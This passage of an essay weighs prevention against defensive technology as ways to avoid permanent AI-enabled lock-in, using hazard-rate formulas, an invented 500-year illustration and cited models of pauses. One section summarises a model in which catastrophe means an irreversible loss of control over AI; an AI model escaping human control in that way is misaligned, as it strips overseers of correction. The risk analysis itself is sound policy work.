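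Some defences spread much faster. WhatsApp encrypted the messages of more than a billion users in about 18 months, finishing in April 2016, because it could send the change to their phones as a software update. Portable air filters take days to install, though someone has to make and pay for them. AI may greatly shorten the time needed to design a defence or prove that software is correct, but it will do less to speed up installation until robots can do that too.

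Only defences of the WhatsApp kind will be ready in time if Clark is right, but if the median expert is right, both slower projects could be finished with years to spare, as long as people keep working on them.

### Why permanence matters

A country can recover from most disasters, but by definition it can't recover from lock-in. The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that lock-in happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rates for all the years in a period gives the total hazard, and then:

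chance of avoiding lock-in = e^(−total hazard)

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this formula for existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A permanent tyranny might meet that definition, but only if it were cruel. The formula still works for anything that can happen only once.

A constant lock-in hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 90% chance of avoiding lock-in for a century, but only 37% for 1,000 years and about 0.005% for 10,000. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves smoothly every century, the cumulative hazard never exceeds about 0.144, so the chance of avoiding lock-in forever is about 87%. Lock-in eventually becomes certain if the hazard stays above any fixed level above zero, so long-term freedom depends on making the world steadily safer.

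Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a strong argument against relying on a permanent halt to technology. They point out that a world stuck at a risky stage faces the same hazard every year for ever. They conclude that faster progress in all fields at once typically lowers total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may be high.

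Their result assumes that later stages are safer, which is far from obvious for lock-in, since better AI could make surveillance and robot armies cheaper. It also fails when dangerous technology advances too fast relative to safety measures. In one example, the hazard after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology and (1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve with time. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is finite and there is some chance of escaping forever, but if A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. Differential technology development aims to keep the total finite.

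### An illustration over 500 years

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year for the first decade, while AI is new and a few projects lead, and 0.1% a year after that. Direct prevention halves the hazard during the first decade and then lapses. Defensive technology is ready only after that decade, and it cuts the later hazard to 0.02% a year. The second row of the table uses a hazard of 10% a year for the first decade and leaves everything else the same.

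| Hazard in the first ten years | Neither strategy | Prevention only | Defence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 50% | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| 10% a year | 23% | 37% | 33% | 55% |

For example, with a hazard of 2% and neither strategy, the total is 10 × 0.02 + 490 × 0.001 = 0.69, and e^(−0.69) is about 50%.

Defence does better in the first row even though it does nothing for ten years, because it works for the remaining 490. Prevention does better in the second row because the early danger is so great that halving it matters more than later protection. The two strategies are equally good at an early hazard of about 7.8% a year. The length of the period matters as much. Over one century instead of five, prevention does better even at an early hazard of 2% a year, by 83% to 80%. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations should therefore put more weight on prevention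 than someone who cares about the distant future.

Each strategy is also worth more when the other is in place. At an early hazard of 2%, prevention adds 5 percentage points on its own and 8 if defences follow. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, similarly argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Surviving one danger gains little if another will soon arrive. If the later hazard is 0.1% a year, getting through the dangerous decade gives people an average of 1,000 more years without lock-in. If good defences lower that hazard to 0.02%, the average rises to 5,000 years.

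### What the illustration leaves out

Defences can decay, as Zomia's did when aircraft and roads reached the hills. If the defences in the first row worked for a century and then failed completely, the chance of avoiding lock-in would fall from 74% to 54%, slightly below the chance with prevention alone. Defences that mostly protected rulers from foreign armies could even increase the later hazard.

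Prevention can also do lasting harm. An inspectorate set up for an emergency might outlast the emergency and give a later ruler the means to take over. In the first row, if prevention raised the later hazard from 0.1% to just over 0.12% a year, the added risk over five centuries would cancel its whole benefit. With an early hazard of 10%, the later hazard would have to reach about 0.2% to do the same. The case for accepting temporary powers is therefore much stronger when the immediate danger is high. These powers should end on a fixed date unless several independent bodies vote to renew them.

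The table also treats the two strategies as failing independently, but a sudden leap in AI could overwhelm regulators and defenders in the same month. If there were a 20% chance of a leap that made both strategies useless, the first row's figure for using both would drop from 82% to about 76%.

Finally, the later danger might fade on its own. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, with the early hazard again at 2%, the chance of avoiding lock-in for ever would be 78% with prevention and 80% with defence. The large advantage of defence in the first row comes from assuming that the world would otherwise stay equally dangerous for five hundred years.

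### What a pause buys

The illustration assumes that prevention halves the early hazard, but a real pause would not reduce all hazards equally. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) separates *step hazard*, the danger of developing a stronger model, from *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. In the case of lock-in, a pause could keep one company from leaping ahead while a government went on using existing AI to watch its people. Slowing down without stopping adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard the same, so it can increase the total risk if nobody uses the time well.

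*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same distinction. In its baseline, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each kind of hazard contributes half of the total hazard. Eliminating step hazard would still leave a 50% chance of catastrophe.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. It could pause at the start, spend the first months entirely on safety, and then resume its old path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, research that would have taken half its computers takes only an eighth of them a year later, so many of the others can keep working on safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI, falls from 75% to 8%.

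The result depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1% and delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. No plan can do both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the main scenario assumes. Gan's main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is also about AI escaping control, not a person using AI to rule, but the general point also applies to Buterin's pause.

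### What to do first

The more valuable strategy can be the less urgent one. In the first row of the table, defence removes about four times as much total hazard as prevention. But delaying prevention by a year during the dangerous decade adds one percentage point of hazard, while delaying defence by a year adds only 0.08 points. A government that could start only one of them this year should start with prevention.

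That conclusion assumes that the dangerous period ends by itself after ten years. If it lasts until defences end it, each year of delay in building them adds almost two percentage points to the risk, and defences become the more urgent task. A government can't know in advance which is true, so it has good reason to begin slow defensive projects at once, even while most of its effort goes into prevention.

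Some of the work can wait for better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. The same may be true of designing vaccines or writing proofs about software. But factories, building codes and trained staff take years to put in place, however good the designs are.

Agreements to share power are the most urgent, because the opportunity disappears once people know who is winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once either country has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that deal. AI researchers face a similar deadline, since they can refuse to work for a reckless company only while it still needs them.

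People who prepare early for a distant danger may misjudge what it will be like, as Ord pointed out in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project. He thought early effort should go largely into choosing a direction, building skills and attracting more people, with narrower projects following later. For defensive technology, this favours training security engineers and cleaning the air over preparing for one particular weapon.

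The two strategies compete more for security engineers than for money. Their funding comes partly from different sources, because a hospital will buy air filters but won't pay for chip inspectors. Security engineers are scarcer, and both strategies need them. Buterin notes in *My response to AI 2027* that much of the secure hardware needed for cyber defence would also help states verify a treaty on advanced chips, so it is worth developing early under either strategy.

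Political attention is probably the hardest resource to share between the two strategies. Legislatures pass few laws on AI, and a company that dislikes limits on its own models has a strong incentive to suggest grants for cybersecurity instead. A treaty could also make ministers think they had solved the problem and could stop paying for defences. One remedy is to fund defences through budgets that don't depend on AI policy, such as those for public health and electricity.

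If time is very short, Buterin suggests giving reliable AI advisers to politicians, civil servants and programmers first, because protecting everyone from manipulation would take too long. He also supports slowing AI development, because he thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a 2026 a16z crypto debate with an advocate of the fastest possible progress, he said eight years to AGI would be safer than four, according to Coinlive.

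If AI develops slowly, much of the early spending on prevention will look premature, and rules written for today's models may be out of date by the time they are needed. Defensive measures such as cleaning air and repairing software would still have prevented a lot of influenza and theft in the meantime.
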